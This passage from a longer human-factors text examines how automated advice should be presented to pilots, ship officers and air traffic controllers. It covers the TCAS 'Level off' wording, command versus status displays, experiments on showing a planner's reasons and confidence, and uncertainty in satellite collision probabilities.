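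The explanation lies in the scoring. The original method compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed at a fixed moment and did not consider how fast the aircraft had been climbing or descending before. The standard pilot response allows five seconds to react and then an acceleration of 0.25 g, which changes vertical speed by about 480 feet a minute every second. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,500 feet a minute when the advisory sounds, then after eight seconds a textbook response leaves it climbing at

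$$2{,}500 - 3 \times 480 \approx 1{,}060 \text{ feet per minute}.$$

The pilot has done exactly what the designers expected, yet the aircraft is still going up.

After experts raised this problem, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method, which counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction. They applied it to the same 759 first "Level off" advisories and found one opposite response. About 63 per cent of pilots followed the advisory as expected, 28 per cent responded too weakly, 5 per cent too strongly, and 4 per cent did not respond measurably.

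IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international federations of controllers and pilots, had already warned that 34 per cent of all advisories in the study led to a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The second method puts the figure at about 1 per cent of all the advisories it scored. Many responses were still late or weak, so the call for better compliance was justified, but the appeal greatly overstated how often pilots flew the wrong way.

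The new data contained one opposite response in 759, whereas the old rate of about 4 per cent would have produced about 30. This large difference agrees with the reasoning behind the new wording, but the two rates are not directly comparable because they were measured differently. The old rate came from one airline's flight data, and the new one came from radar covering many operators. The radar system updated its tracks only every four seconds, and the scoring ignored changes of up to 300 feet a minute as noise, so this method could miss wrong movements that pilots corrected at once, which made up most of the old errors. Michalski and Drozdowski also assumed that every aircraft in their data already had version 7.1. A fair comparison would apply one scoring method to similar recordings from before and after the change.

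Pilots still occasionally manoeuvre opposite to TCAS advisories. Drozdowski describes a later encounter in which a crew flew against their advisory and learned of it only from the investigation.

### Commanding an action or showing the situation

A command such as "Level off" gives the operator an action to carry out, while a status display shows the situation and leaves the operator to choose the action. On a ship, "Steer 010 degrees now" is a command, while a chart with the other vessels' predicted positions shows status. Much of the argument for commands is about time, since a pilot with 20 seconds left cannot compare several manoeuvres. TCAS also coordinates its advisories so that two crews do not both climb or both descend. That coordination fails if one crew does not follow its advisory, as happened before the Überlingen collision in 2002.

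The argument for status displays depends on what happens when the machine is wrong. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested this with aircraft icing in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Ice on either the wings or the tailplane can cause a stall. The pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall generally by pulling back on the controls and reducing the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse.

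Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which they encountered icing. Nine had a status display with information about the icing, nine had a command display with recommended actions, and nine had no aid. The experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the icing began, and whether the autopilot was on.

Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots with no aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did the most harm with the command display and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

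That conclusion is stronger than the experiment can support for every case. Each group had only nine pilots, and the right choice depends on how often the advice is wrong as well as on how much harm wrong advice does. Let $p$ be the proportion of occasions on which the advice is right. Let $g$ be the reduction in operator errors that a command brings, compared with a status display, when the advice is right, and let $c$ be the increase in errors when it is wrong. If all errors are equally serious, the command display produces fewer of them overall when

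$$p\,g > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

In an invented example, a command prevents 2 errors per 100 pieces of good advice and adds 30 per 100 pieces of bad advice. It reduces errors overall only if the advice is right more than about 94 per cent of the time. If it prevents 10 errors instead of 2, perhaps because operators have very little time, the threshold falls to 75 per cent. Designers need these figures for the situations in which operators will depend on the advice, because a planner that is right 99 per cent of the time in open water may do much worse in a crowded harbour entrance, where the officer also has less time to notice a mistake.

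Pilots with inaccurate status information also did worse than pilots with none, so a status display is not always the safe choice. But it lets the operator compare the displayed information with what they can see or feel. A display can also combine command and status by giving the command first and the facts behind it alongside. This takes more space and reading time, and the 2001 experiment did not test a combined display.

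### "Go here" and "keep out of here"

A graphic display can mark the manoeuvre to make, the manoeuvres to avoid, or both. The TCAS vertical speed display marks both, with a green area to fly to and a red area to avoid. Some aircraft instead show the advisory on the attitude display, which represents the aircraft's nose against the horizon. This version has no green area. A red shape covers the pitch angles to avoid, and the pilot moves the nose symbol out of it.

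Incidents with the "Adjust vertical speed" instruction suggested that the red pitch shape worked better than the vertical speed display. In 2007 Arino and colleagues said that analysts had found pilots responding in the opposite direction to initial advisories only on aircraft with vertical speed displays, although EUROCONTROL's 2003 bulletin mentions a similar event on an aircraft with the red pitch shape. Many pilots and airlines also preferred the pitch version. The likely reason is that the nose symbol moves in the same direction as the pilot's action, so pilots move the stick in the direction that the symbol must go to leave the red.

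The two displays differed in more than their symbols. One showed pitch and the other showed vertical speed, often on a small, cramped scale. The evidence therefore does not show that "keep out" symbols are better in general. A fair test would draw both kinds of symbol on the same scale and measure how often pilots moved the wrong way.

"Keep out" symbols also have a weakness, because they don't show the pilot where to go. When a climb or descent has created enough distance, TCAS weakens its advisory and the pilot should level off. On a display with only a red shape, the aircraft is already outside the red, and nothing marks where it should go next. EUROCONTROL describes a Fokker 100 whose crew correctly climbed away from a light aircraft but kept climbing after the advisory weakened. They ended up 1,100 feet from their cleared height, compared with about 200 feet in a simulation of the correct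 response. Version 7.0 had added a green area to vertical speed displays for this situation, but in 2002 about 30 per cent of deviations were still more than 600 feet, and many of those were unnecessary.

Pilots can also misread a green area by taking a limit for a target. When TCAS permitted a climb of up to 1,000 feet a minute, pilots could climb more slowly, but they often climbed at the full rate and passed through their cleared height. One pilot in the Toulouse trials said the red area in the old advisory looked like a danger he had to escape, and he might escape on the wrong side. With "Level off", he already knew the direction from the spoken phrase, and the red area only confirmed it.

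For a ship's planner, a single suggested route is a "go here" symbol, and shaded water around other vessels is a "keep out" symbol. The route gives the officer a manoeuvre but hides the alternatives, while the shading shows several ways out and leaves the officer to choose. The shading must move with the other vessels, or the officer will judge a future position by where the danger is now. If time is short and only one side is safe, a designer should also state the direction in words, because a correctly coloured area can still suggest the wrong movement.

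### Fixed phrases and free text

Language models can now write an instruction to suit each encounter. TCAS used one phrase, "Adjust vertical speed", for four limits in either a climb or a descent. A model could instead write "Reduce your climb to 1,000 feet a minute", which gives the direction, the quantity and the unit. A fixed phrase is therefore not always clearer, because a small vocabulary can force designers to give one phrase several meanings.

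People can test and learn fixed phrases before they need them. The Toulouse trials could check "Level off" with both native and non-native English speakers because every pilot heard the same words, and the two groups' ratings showed no difference. A model may express the same advice as "ease the climb", "limit your ascent" or "hold no more than 1,000 up". Each version needs the same check for second meanings, and an operator who has learned one may hesitate over another. A test of a few sentences is weak evidence about the thousands the model might write later.

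The length of a spoken message also matters. At 150 words a minute, "Level off, level off" takes less than two seconds, while a 25-word explanation takes ten. A pilot responding to TCAS has only seconds to act, and the explanation could use up much of that time. A ship's bridge crew with several minutes to act may have time for ten seconds of speech or a short written paragraph.

The operator may also have to repeat the advice to someone else. In the earlier simulator trials, pilots caused confusion when they reported "Adjust vertical speed" advisories to controllers, and the wording "Level off" reduced that confusion. An air traffic controller who received free text would have to turn it into standard radio phrases for the pilot, and could make a mistake doing so.

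Giving a language model a fixed list of actions is one way to stop it from inventing instructions. *Foundation Models on the Bridge* (2025) tested this for autonomous vessels, using models that interpret camera images as well as text. The model looks for hazards whose meaning ordinary planners miss, such as a flag that warns of divers, and picks one cautious manoeuvre from paths already checked to lie on navigable water. A human can override it at any time. The researchers used 40 harbour scenes to measure how well the models understood a scene, how quickly they answered and how closely their choices matched those of people. These measurements help show whether a model can choose a sensible action, but not how accurately an officer under pressure would read a sentence it wrote.

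The TCAS trials leave the same gap, because they compared one fixed phrase with another. An experiment to close this gap would give operators the same appropriate manoeuvre in a fixed phrase and in generated text, then record what they thought it meant, what they did and how long they took. It would also need some sentences with the wrong direction or number, because a fluent sentence can state the opposite of what the planner chose. This error differs from a misreading because the operator understands the message correctly, but the message does not match the plan.

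For now, the safer way to present urgent advice is to fill a fixed sentence directly from the planner's output, for example "Proposal: turn to starboard, new course 010 degrees, start now. Approve?" Software can check each field against the planned manoeuvre before the message appears. When there is time, the system can answer questions about unusual circumstances with generated text, shown in a separate part of the screen so that the officer does not have to search a paragraph for the instruction.

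## Choosing how much of the planner's reasoning to show

The message "Proposal: turn to starboard, new course 010 degrees, start now. Approve?" leaves little doubt about the manoeuvre but does not help the officer judge whether it is a good one. A designer can add the planner's reasons, but each addition takes time to read and can itself cause a misreading, so the designer has to choose which reasons are worth including.

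### What the planner is doing, why, and what it expects

Transparency means showing the operator what the planner detects, plans and predicts, and why. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a three-level model that Chen and others published in 2014. Each level supports one of the three steps of situation awareness.

| Level | What the operator learns | Example on a ship |
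|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the planner is doing and its goal | "Turning to 010 degrees to give way" |
| 2 | Why it chose this | "Vessel to starboard is on a collision course" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how likely success is | "Will pass 0.9 miles astern of her in 12 minutes" |

The levels are kinds of information, and a display can include level 3 without level 2. The deck officer students who misread the dotted red line could see where the ship would go, but they lacked the level 3 information that it would pass astern of the first vessel. A true reason, such as "giving way to both vessels", would not have corrected their mistake. A designer who has found a likely misreading should therefore ask which kind of information would correct it.

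For their ship display, van de Merwe and colleagues used layers instead of these levels. The first layer shows the chosen manoeuvre, because a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The next layer adds the analysis behind it, marking the vessel on a collision course in red and any other vessel that affected the manoeuvre in orange. The last layer adds the input, including every vessel the system has detected and the state of its sensors.

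### The convoy experiment

Wright and colleagues tested level 2 information with a simulated military convoy. Sixty participants, aged 21 on average, each supervised three vehicles through a city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering a commander's questions. Over three missions of about half an hour each, a software agent called RoboLeader proposed 18 detours around possible hazards. Twelve were sound, but the other six were wrong because a message from the commander, for instance that the hazard had cleared, meant the convoy should stay on its route.

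One group of 20 saw only that RoboLeader recommended a detour. Another 20 also saw a reason, such as "due to Potential IED" (a homemade bomb). The remaining 20 saw the reason and the number of hours since the hazard report.

Participants shown no reasons accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong detours. Those shown reasons accepted 1.14, and those shown reasons and ages accepted 2.65.

A reason probably helped because participants could check it against the commander's messages. If RoboLeader proposed a detour because of a possible bomb, but the commander had reported that the danger was over, the reason no longer held. Every group received these messages, but participants without reasons had to work out for themselves which message mattered to which detour. Reasons did not simply make people more inclined to refuse, since all three groups refused about one of the 12 sound detours, and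 the small differences between them could have been chance.

Participants differed more widely than the averages suggest. Eight accepted all six wrong detours, and six of those eight were shown no reasons. Seventeen accepted none, and 15 of those were shown reasons, with or without ages.

A buyer choosing between the three displays from participants' ratings of RoboLeader would have rejected the one that worked best. The group with reasons but no ages made the fewest mistakes, yet it rated RoboLeader lowest for usability, at 40.75 out of 56, compared with 46.75 from the group without reasons and 45.75 from the group with ages. It also gave the lowest trust score, although only the difference from the group with ages was statistically significant. Wright and colleagues think these participants were more critical of the advice, which would explain both results.

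### Ambiguity or overload

Adding the age of a report more than doubled the number of wrong detours people accepted. The difference was 1.5 acceptances out of six, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.7, so the harm was probably real but its size is uncertain. Wright and colleagues mainly blame ambiguity, but also write that the extra information began to overwhelm participants. The cause matters to a designer because training or a better label might fix ambiguity, while overload calls for removing information from the screen.

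Most of the measurements suggest that the addition, which was only a few characters long, did not overload participants. Overall workload ratings, pupil size and eye movements did not differ significantly between the groups, although the eye data covered only 12 people in each group. Participants who saw the ages felt less hurried than those who saw reasons alone (45.75 against 61.75 on the workload questionnaire) and less frustrated (34.00 against 48.50). They also answered questions about their surroundings better.

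These figures do not rule out overload. People who give up checking advice have more time for other tasks, so they may feel less hurried. Participants filled in the questionnaire after all three missions, so it could not show whether they had struggled early on and then left the decisions to RoboLeader.

The age of a report may have been ambiguous because the researchers told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. If a report of a bomb is six hours old, one person may think that the bomb has probably gone and refuse the detour, while another may think that nobody has cleared it in six hours and accept. Whether to take the detour depended on the commander's message, not on the age. But the researchers did not ask participants how they interpreted the ages, so the ambiguity is only inferred from the design of the experiment.

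Another possible explanation is that the group that saw the ages understood them but took them as a sign of quality. A time stamp can make a message look better researched, and this group gave RoboLeader the highest trust score of the three.

A further experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group a rule, such as "if the commander's message is newer than the report, follow the commander". If ambiguity caused the extra mistakes, the rule should remove most of them. If overload caused them, the mistakes should remain, and an equally long but unambiguous addition should do similar harm. The experimenters should also ask each participant what the number meant. Until someone runs this test, the safest lesson is to display only facts that operators have learned how to use.

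### When the map already contains the reasons

In their second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave 60 new participants a fuller map, which marked hazards on the proposed detour as well as on the original route. RoboLeader also gave longer reasons, listing every hazard and whether it had counted for a lot, a moderate amount or a little. This time, giving reasons made almost no difference.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
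|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong detours accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: sound detours refused, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Second experiment: wrong detours accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: sound detours refused, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |

When the planner gave no reasons, people with the fuller map accepted far fewer wrong detours than people with the basic map, but they refused 31 per cent of the sound ones, compared with 7 per cent in the first experiment. Their total mistakes were slightly higher, at 4.75 out of 18 decisions compared with 4.1 for the basic map. The two experiments used different people, so this comparison is loose, but it suggests that the extra facts made participants more likely to refuse advice without making them better at judging it.

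The second experiment also offers a little more evidence of overload. Participants with the longest messages spotted fewer threats on the camera feeds than the other two groups. Across all three groups, people with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong advice. Workload ratings again did not rise with message length, but a list of hazards, weights and ages may still have overloaded some people, even if a single time stamp did not.

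Reading the planner's reasons was easier in both experiments than it would be on a ship's bridge. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so the danger did not increase while they read. A third of the advice was wrong, which gave people frequent cause to check it. Operators whose planner is nearly always right may stop reading its reasons long before they encounter a bad one.

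### Navigators and deck officer students

Koen van de Merwe and his co-authors tested their layered ship display on 34 navigators. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues report that the navigators had to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload.

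Van de Merwe first reviewed 17 published studies, then observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they need to know, and developed the display in workshops with five navigators. The team drew up 70 traffic situations, with and without obstacles that limited the ship's room to turn.

The workload result agrees with the convoy experiments and weakens the objection that more layers must tire the reader. However, interpreting a display is a different task from deciding whether to refuse bad advice, so the study is better evidence about misreading than about incorrect acceptance. The situations were also simpler than real traffic can be, with the ship never in conflict with more than one vessel at a time and no bad weather or technical failures.

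*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three plant-control experiments that give reason for caution. Transparency helped operators in the two where automation ran individual components, but not in the third, where automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays. A ship planner that selects and carries out an entire manoeuvre seems closer to the third case.

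The student experiment by Madsen and colleagues shows that people can miss poor advice when they get almost no explanation. Four of the eight routes were deliberately sub-optimal, yet two of the seven students reported no misleading suggestions. When only one other ship was involved, students could usually work out the reason for a route from the traffic and the COLREGs. Five of the seven said this became much harder when the system had to account for several ships.

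All seven students wanted a simulation function, and one idea was to animate the suggested manoeuvre and no action in separate windows. Four students wanted to know which rule the system had applied and why it thought the manoeuvre was right. Three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted a ranked list of alternatives. Most of these requests were for facts that a navigator can check. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022), a study of explanations from software agents, likewise found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones.

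But every student saw the same plain route, so the experiment cannot show whether any of these additions would have improved their decisions. The signs of passivity in the later study from Madsen's group, like the convoy results, suggest that people do not always prefer the display that helps them most.

### "Why this manoeuvre and not that one?"

People who ask for a reason usually have an alternative in mind. An officer who expected the ship to slow down wants to know why it is turning instead, and a list of everything the planner considered would make the answer hard to find. A contrastive explanation answers only that question by comparing the planner's choice with a named alternative.

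Jose and colleagues generate such explanations from the planner's own scores. As the planner adds up separate costs for each candidate manoeuvre, software can keep those costs and compare them afterwards. Let $\tau^*$ be the chosen manoeuvre and $\tau'$ the alternative. For each cost $f$ in situation $S$, the advantage of the chosen manoeuvre is

$$A_f = f(S,\tau') - f(S,\tau^*).$$

The software picks the cost with the largest advantage and translates it into terms a navigator uses. For example, collision risk becomes the distance at the closest point of approach, and a breach of the COLREGs becomes a rule number. A fixed template turns the result into a sentence.

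The software shows how each proposal compares with the original route and with the best candidate of a particular kind, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed. In the study, the researchers picked the kind by hand for each encounter, based on what a seafarer would probably have in mind. The software also simulates the encounter in advance, so the explanation can appear before the ship has to turn.

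In the following invented example, a ship must give way to a vessel on her starboard side. Lower costs are better.

| Manoeuvre | Collision risk | Rule breaches | Departure from plan | Total | Passing distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 30 degrees to starboard | 20 | 0 | 28 | 48 | 0.9 miles |
| Slow to half speed | 36 | 0 | 13 | 49 | 0.6 miles |
| Keep course and speed | 90 | 20 | 0 | 110 | 0.1 miles |

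The planner chooses the turn. Compared with keeping course and speed, the turn has an advantage of 70 on collision risk and 20 on rule breaches, and a disadvantage of 28 on departure from the plan. Compared with slowing down, it has an advantage of 16 on collision risk and a disadvantage of 15 on departure from the plan. Collision risk is the largest advantage both times, so the officer reads:

- "Turning to starboard passes the other vessel at 0.9 miles. Keeping course and speed passes her at 0.1 miles."
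- "Turning to starboard passes the other vessel at 0.9 miles. Slowing down passes her at 0.6 miles."

Both sentences are true and look alike, but the turn beat the original route by 62 points and beat slowing down by only one. If the designers had given departure from the plan 10 per cent more weight, the turn would have scored 50.8 and slowing down 50.3, and the planner would have proposed slowing down. An officer who prefers to slow down therefore has good grounds for it, but can't see them in the sentence.

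The method always favours the proposal because it reports an advantage and never a disadvantage. It can always find an advantage, since a manoeuvre with a lower total than the alternative must be better on at least one cost. A designer could correct this by also reporting the largest disadvantage and marking close results, for example "Slowing down scores almost the same and stays closer to the plan." The message would be longer, and someone would have to test whether this helps officers judge the advice.

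The comparison also covers only manoeuvres that the planner can simulate. It could not help the officers who wanted to contact the two head-on vessels, because the planner does not score radio calls.

### What four officers made of it

The four officers held, or had held, management-level certificates. Each watched videos of four encounters, with on-screen explanations, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. They could pause and rewind the videos. Each session took 30 to 45 minutes.

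The officers rated the explanations favourably for helping them understand the system, and they rated having an alternative as useful. They were less sure that the explanations contained enough information for a decision, and their answers about reacting quickly suggested extra work. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the drawn route was enough. Another thought they would be useful with several ships and could shorten reaction times. In the encounter with two head-on vessels, one officer found the proposal easier to accept because of the comparison.

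Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative manoeuvre themselves. One objected to being offered a speed reduction, since ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision unless they have to. A comparison with a manoeuvre the officer would never consider takes time to read without answering a question the officer has.

The study cannot show that the explanations improved any decision, because all four officers saw them in every encounter and might have accepted the same proposals without them. Jose and colleagues also warn that people may rate a new idea highly because it is new. The simulated ship was an 8-metre boat that could turn quickly, and one officer pointed out that comparisons might matter more on a large ship, where a poor choice is harder to undo. The researchers also assumed that the planner knew the exact position of every other vessel, which removed one of the main reasons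 for having a supervisor.

### A faithful explanation of an incomplete picture

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led the planner to its choice. The sentences from Jose and colleagues are faithful because they come directly from the costs, but they are incomplete. Even a complete and faithful explanation can only describe the situation as the planner has recorded it.

Suppose that in the invented example a small wooden fishing boat lies half a mile off the starboard bow. It does not broadcast its position, and the radar has not detected it. The planner calculates collision risk from its list of vessels, so a boat that is not on the list does not affect any manoeuvre's score. The turn to starboard still scores 20 and slowing down still scores 36, so the advantage and the sentence shown to the officer are unchanged. The officer reads that the ship will pass the other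 vessel at 0.9 miles, which is true, but the ship is turning towards the fishing boat.

Showing all seven of the planner's costs, or the full table of candidates, would not help, because every number comes from the same list. The officer can discover the mistake only by comparing the list with something else, such as the view from the window or a report on the radio. The convoy participants made this kind of comparison when they checked RoboLeader's reason against the commander's message.

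The most useful thing to show may therefore be the list of vessels that the planner has taken into account. If the chart marks each one, an officer who sees an unmarked boat through the window knows at once that the advice does not account for it. The input layer designed by van de Merwe and colleagues does this, and three of Madsen's students asked for something similar. However, a missing mark is easy to overlook, and a remote supervisor may see only what the planner's own sensors supply. A similar problem arises when the planner has detected a vessel but expects her to hold her course. The explanation will include her, but the passing distance it gives will be correct only if she does.

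### What air traffic controllers could diagnose

Controllers have recently tried out a display of this kind. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports early findings from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Controllers commented aloud while watching two software agents direct simulated traffic.

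For each aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do with it. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, uses optimisation to plan for many aircraft together, and its display also drew its complete plans. Both displays listed recent instructions to aircraft.

The highlighting let controllers find a specific fault in Hawk, which was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another. Without the highlighting, they would have seen only an unnecessary instruction. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the speed difference was only 12 knots. At that rate the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers considered the risk negligible.

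In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. The controllers could see from the instructions that this was "over controlling", but they did not understand why Hawk did it. Highlighting relevant traffic shows what an agent is reacting to, but it might not have explained this mistake, which may have had some other cause.

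Falcon's plans gave controllers more information but were harder to read. When a new aircraft enters the sector, Falcon identifies the traffic relevant to it, then the traffic relevant to that traffic, and adjusts all the plans together, so explaining one turn may require looking at several other aircraft. One controller called it "a lot to interpret" and saw advantages in both agents. The complete plan reflects Falcon's decision more faithfully, but a busy controller may find a partial one more useful.

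Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part, and the controllers commented on the agents' decisions but did not have to approve them in live traffic. The study shows that experts can use such a display to diagnose faults, but not how often they would do so under pressure. Diagnosis also depended on the controllers' own judgement of which aircraft mattered, which a trainee might lack. Transparency did not guarantee trust either. One controller described becoming steadily more negative about an agent that repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft.

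A planner based on machine learning may have no list of relevant traffic to show. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a neural network to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step the network estimates the future reward, $Q$, of turning left, turning right or flying straight on, and the aircraft follows the highest estimate. The explanation is a bar chart of

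$$\frac{\partial Q_{\max}}{\partial s},$$

which measures how much the highest estimate would change if an input $s$, such as the aircraft's position, changed slightly. Near the no-fly zone, the bars for the zone's position were the tallest.

A controller could infer that the zone mattered at that moment, but not why the aircraft turned left rather than right, because that depends on the difference between two estimates and the chart uses only the highest one. The bars also do not show the planned route or how far from the zone the aircraft will pass. Mehmeti and colleagues present the method as a first step and did not test it with controllers. Such a chart may help an engineer check a network, but it gives a controller little to compare with the traffic.

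### When to show reasons

How much to show depends mainly on how long the operator has and whether they know anything that the planner does not.

Whenever a ship's officer has time to judge the advice, the screen should show which vessels the manoeuvre is meant to avoid, on which side and at what distance the ship will pass them, and the main reason in a few words. The vessels the planner has taken into account should also stay marked, because an officer who hasn't noticed that one is missing won't know to ask about it. For the ship in the invented example, the message might read "Proposal: turn 30 degrees to starboard, start now. Gives way to the vessel on the starboard side and passes 0.9 miles astern of her. Approve?"

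Comparisons with other manoeuvres, individual cost terms and sensor details are better shown on request. An officer facing one crossing vessel can usually see why the ship should turn, and the officers in the study by Jose and colleagues disagreed about when explanations should appear. An officer who is considering slowing down can press a button marked "Why not slow down?", and others can ignore it.

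This arrangement is weak because only officers who already have doubts will press the button. Those who trust the planner too much will not ask, so the system should automatically show a failed sensor, a conflict with more than one vessel, or an alternative that scored almost as well. Designers will have to set the threshold for a close score by testing, because officers soon stop reading a warning that appears in every encounter. For officers who trust the planner too much, a safeguard such as having them choose a manoeuvre before they see the advice may help more than any explanation.

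The display should leave out the planner's reasons when the operator has no time to use them, as when a pilot is responding to a TCAS resolution advisory. A fuller explanation is more useful after the flight, when the crew and investigators can compare it with what happened.

Designers should also leave out any item that operators have no agreed way of using. The ages of the convoy reports failed for this reason, and a bare confidence score can too. Designers should also leave out reasons that do not come from the planner's own calculation. A language model that sees only the chosen route can write a plausible justification for it, but an officer who checks that justification is only checking the model's guess about why the planner chose the route.

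## Showing uncertainty without misleading the reader

Suppose a ship's AI planner proposes a turn to 010 degrees and adds "Confidence 80%". The officer cannot tell what the percentage refers to, but needs to know this to respond correctly when the figure is low.

| What the figure refers to | What a low figure means | What the officer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The other vessel may not be where the chart shows her | Look out of the window, check the radar |
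| Prediction | She may not keep her present course and speed | Call her on the radio, keep watching her |
| Choice of manoeuvre | Another manoeuvre scored almost as well | Choose either |
| Success of the manoeuvre | The ship may pass too close even after turning | Turn earlier or further |

It is easy to confuse the probability that a manoeuvre is the best option with the probability that it will keep the ship safe. In the earlier invented example, turning to starboard was only slightly better than slowing down, and both manoeuvres kept the ship clear. An accurate probability that the turn was the best option would be low, and an officer who took it for the chance of a safe passage might refuse both. The opposite error can happen in a crowded channel, where one turn is plainly the best available but still leaves a real risk of collision.

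A label such as "Other vessel's position: uncertain" removes this doubt, but the officer also needs to know which values should change their decision. The convoy participants saw the age of each report without knowing this.

### A confidence figure that changed nothing

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested a confidence figure in a simplified ship simulation and found that it changed neither how often people followed the advice nor how safely they steered. Their 2025 paper, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gives a fuller account of the experiment.

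Fifty-six psychology students each steered a simulated ship through 40 encounters on their own computers. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose. They could turn 15 or 30 degrees either way but could not change speed. The ship had to turn in 32 of the encounters, and in eight of those Caskade recommended the worse direction. After each encounter the students saw a score for safety, efficiency and following the collision rules. Half of them also saw a percentage beside each recommendation, which the researchers described as Caskade's confidence that this was the best manoeuvre.

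Students who saw the percentage followed 75.3 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 72.2 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The percentage also did not make students better at telling good advice from bad. They followed 76.2 per cent of the correct recommendations with the percentage and 74.5 per cent without it. They also followed more of the wrong recommendations with the percentage (60.6 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent without it), though this difference could also be chance. When the advice was correct, the ships passed each other at about the same distance in both groups (50 and 47.8 pixels on the screen). With only eight wrong recommendations per student, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on how people handle bad advice.

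The percentages may explain the result. The researchers based them on each encounter's difficulty, meaning how little difference there was between turning left and turning right.

| Difficulty | Displayed confidence | Correct recommendations | Recommendations followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 80.6% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73.4% |
| High | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64.3% |

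Caskade's accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 per cent, but its displayed confidence varied by only 15 points, so the figure was too low in the easy encounters and too high in the hard ones. Even the lowest figure, 65 per cent, gave students who believed it no clear reason to ignore the advice unless they trusted their own judgement more than that.

The students may not have needed the figure either. Across both groups, they followed Caskade less often in hard encounters, and Pharmer and colleagues think the students had learned from their scores that it made more mistakes there. The task was also simple, with only one other ship, and no experienced navigators took part.

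Other research is more favourable. Pharmer and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. But the meta-analysis combined confidence ratings with other kinds of transparency, such as showing raw data and explaining the algorithm, so it does not show that confidence ratings alone help. Pharmer and colleagues also list earlier studies in which displaying confidence or uncertainty helped, including a 2013 study of drivers by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath.

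In a companion experiment, researchers told 72 students in advance that Caskade took the collision rules into account. These students followed 61 per cent of its correct recommendations to turn left, which went against the rule they had learned, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier study. However, the two studies used different students and different versions of Caskade's formula, which weakens the evidence that telling students this helped. The 2025 paper also gives the earlier figure elsewhere as 63 per cent, which would mean there was no improvement.

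### Why a low collision probability can mean two things

Satellite operators use an uncertainty figure to decide whether to move. When two objects are due to pass close to each other, tracking data give a predicted miss distance $d$ and an uncertainty $s$, the standard deviation of the error in the objects' relative position. If $R$ is the combined radius of the two objects, the collision probability is approximately

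$$P = \frac{R^2}{2s^2}\,\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The fraction $R^2/2s^2$ compares the size of the objects with the area in which they might be. The exponential is close to 1 when the predicted miss is much smaller than the uncertainty and close to 0 when it is much larger.

For example, a satellite and another object might have a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of 200 metres. The operator moves the satellite if the probability of collision exceeds 0.0001.

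| Uncertainty $s$ | $R^2/2s^2$ | Exponential | Collision probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.02 | 0.00034 | 0.0000067 | No manoeuvre |
| 141 m | 0.0025 | 0.37 | 0.00092 | Manoeuvre |
| 2,000 m | 0.0000125 | 0.995 | 0.000012 | No manoeuvre |

With an uncertainty of 50 metres, the collision probability is low because the predicted miss distance is four times the likely error, so the satellites will almost certainly pass clear of each other. With an uncertainty of 2,000 metres, the probability is low because the satellites could be almost anywhere within several kilometres and would have to come within 10 metres of each other to collide. The decision is the same in both cases, but only the 50-metre case gives good evidence of safety.

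Specialists call a low collision probability "robust" when it comes from good data and "diluted" when it comes from poor data. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, illustrate the difference with two cars in a large car park. If someone knows that the cars are on opposite sides, they can be confident that the cars are not next to each other. If they know only that both cars are somewhere in the car park, the cars are still unlikely to be side by side, but nothing they know about these cars rules it out.

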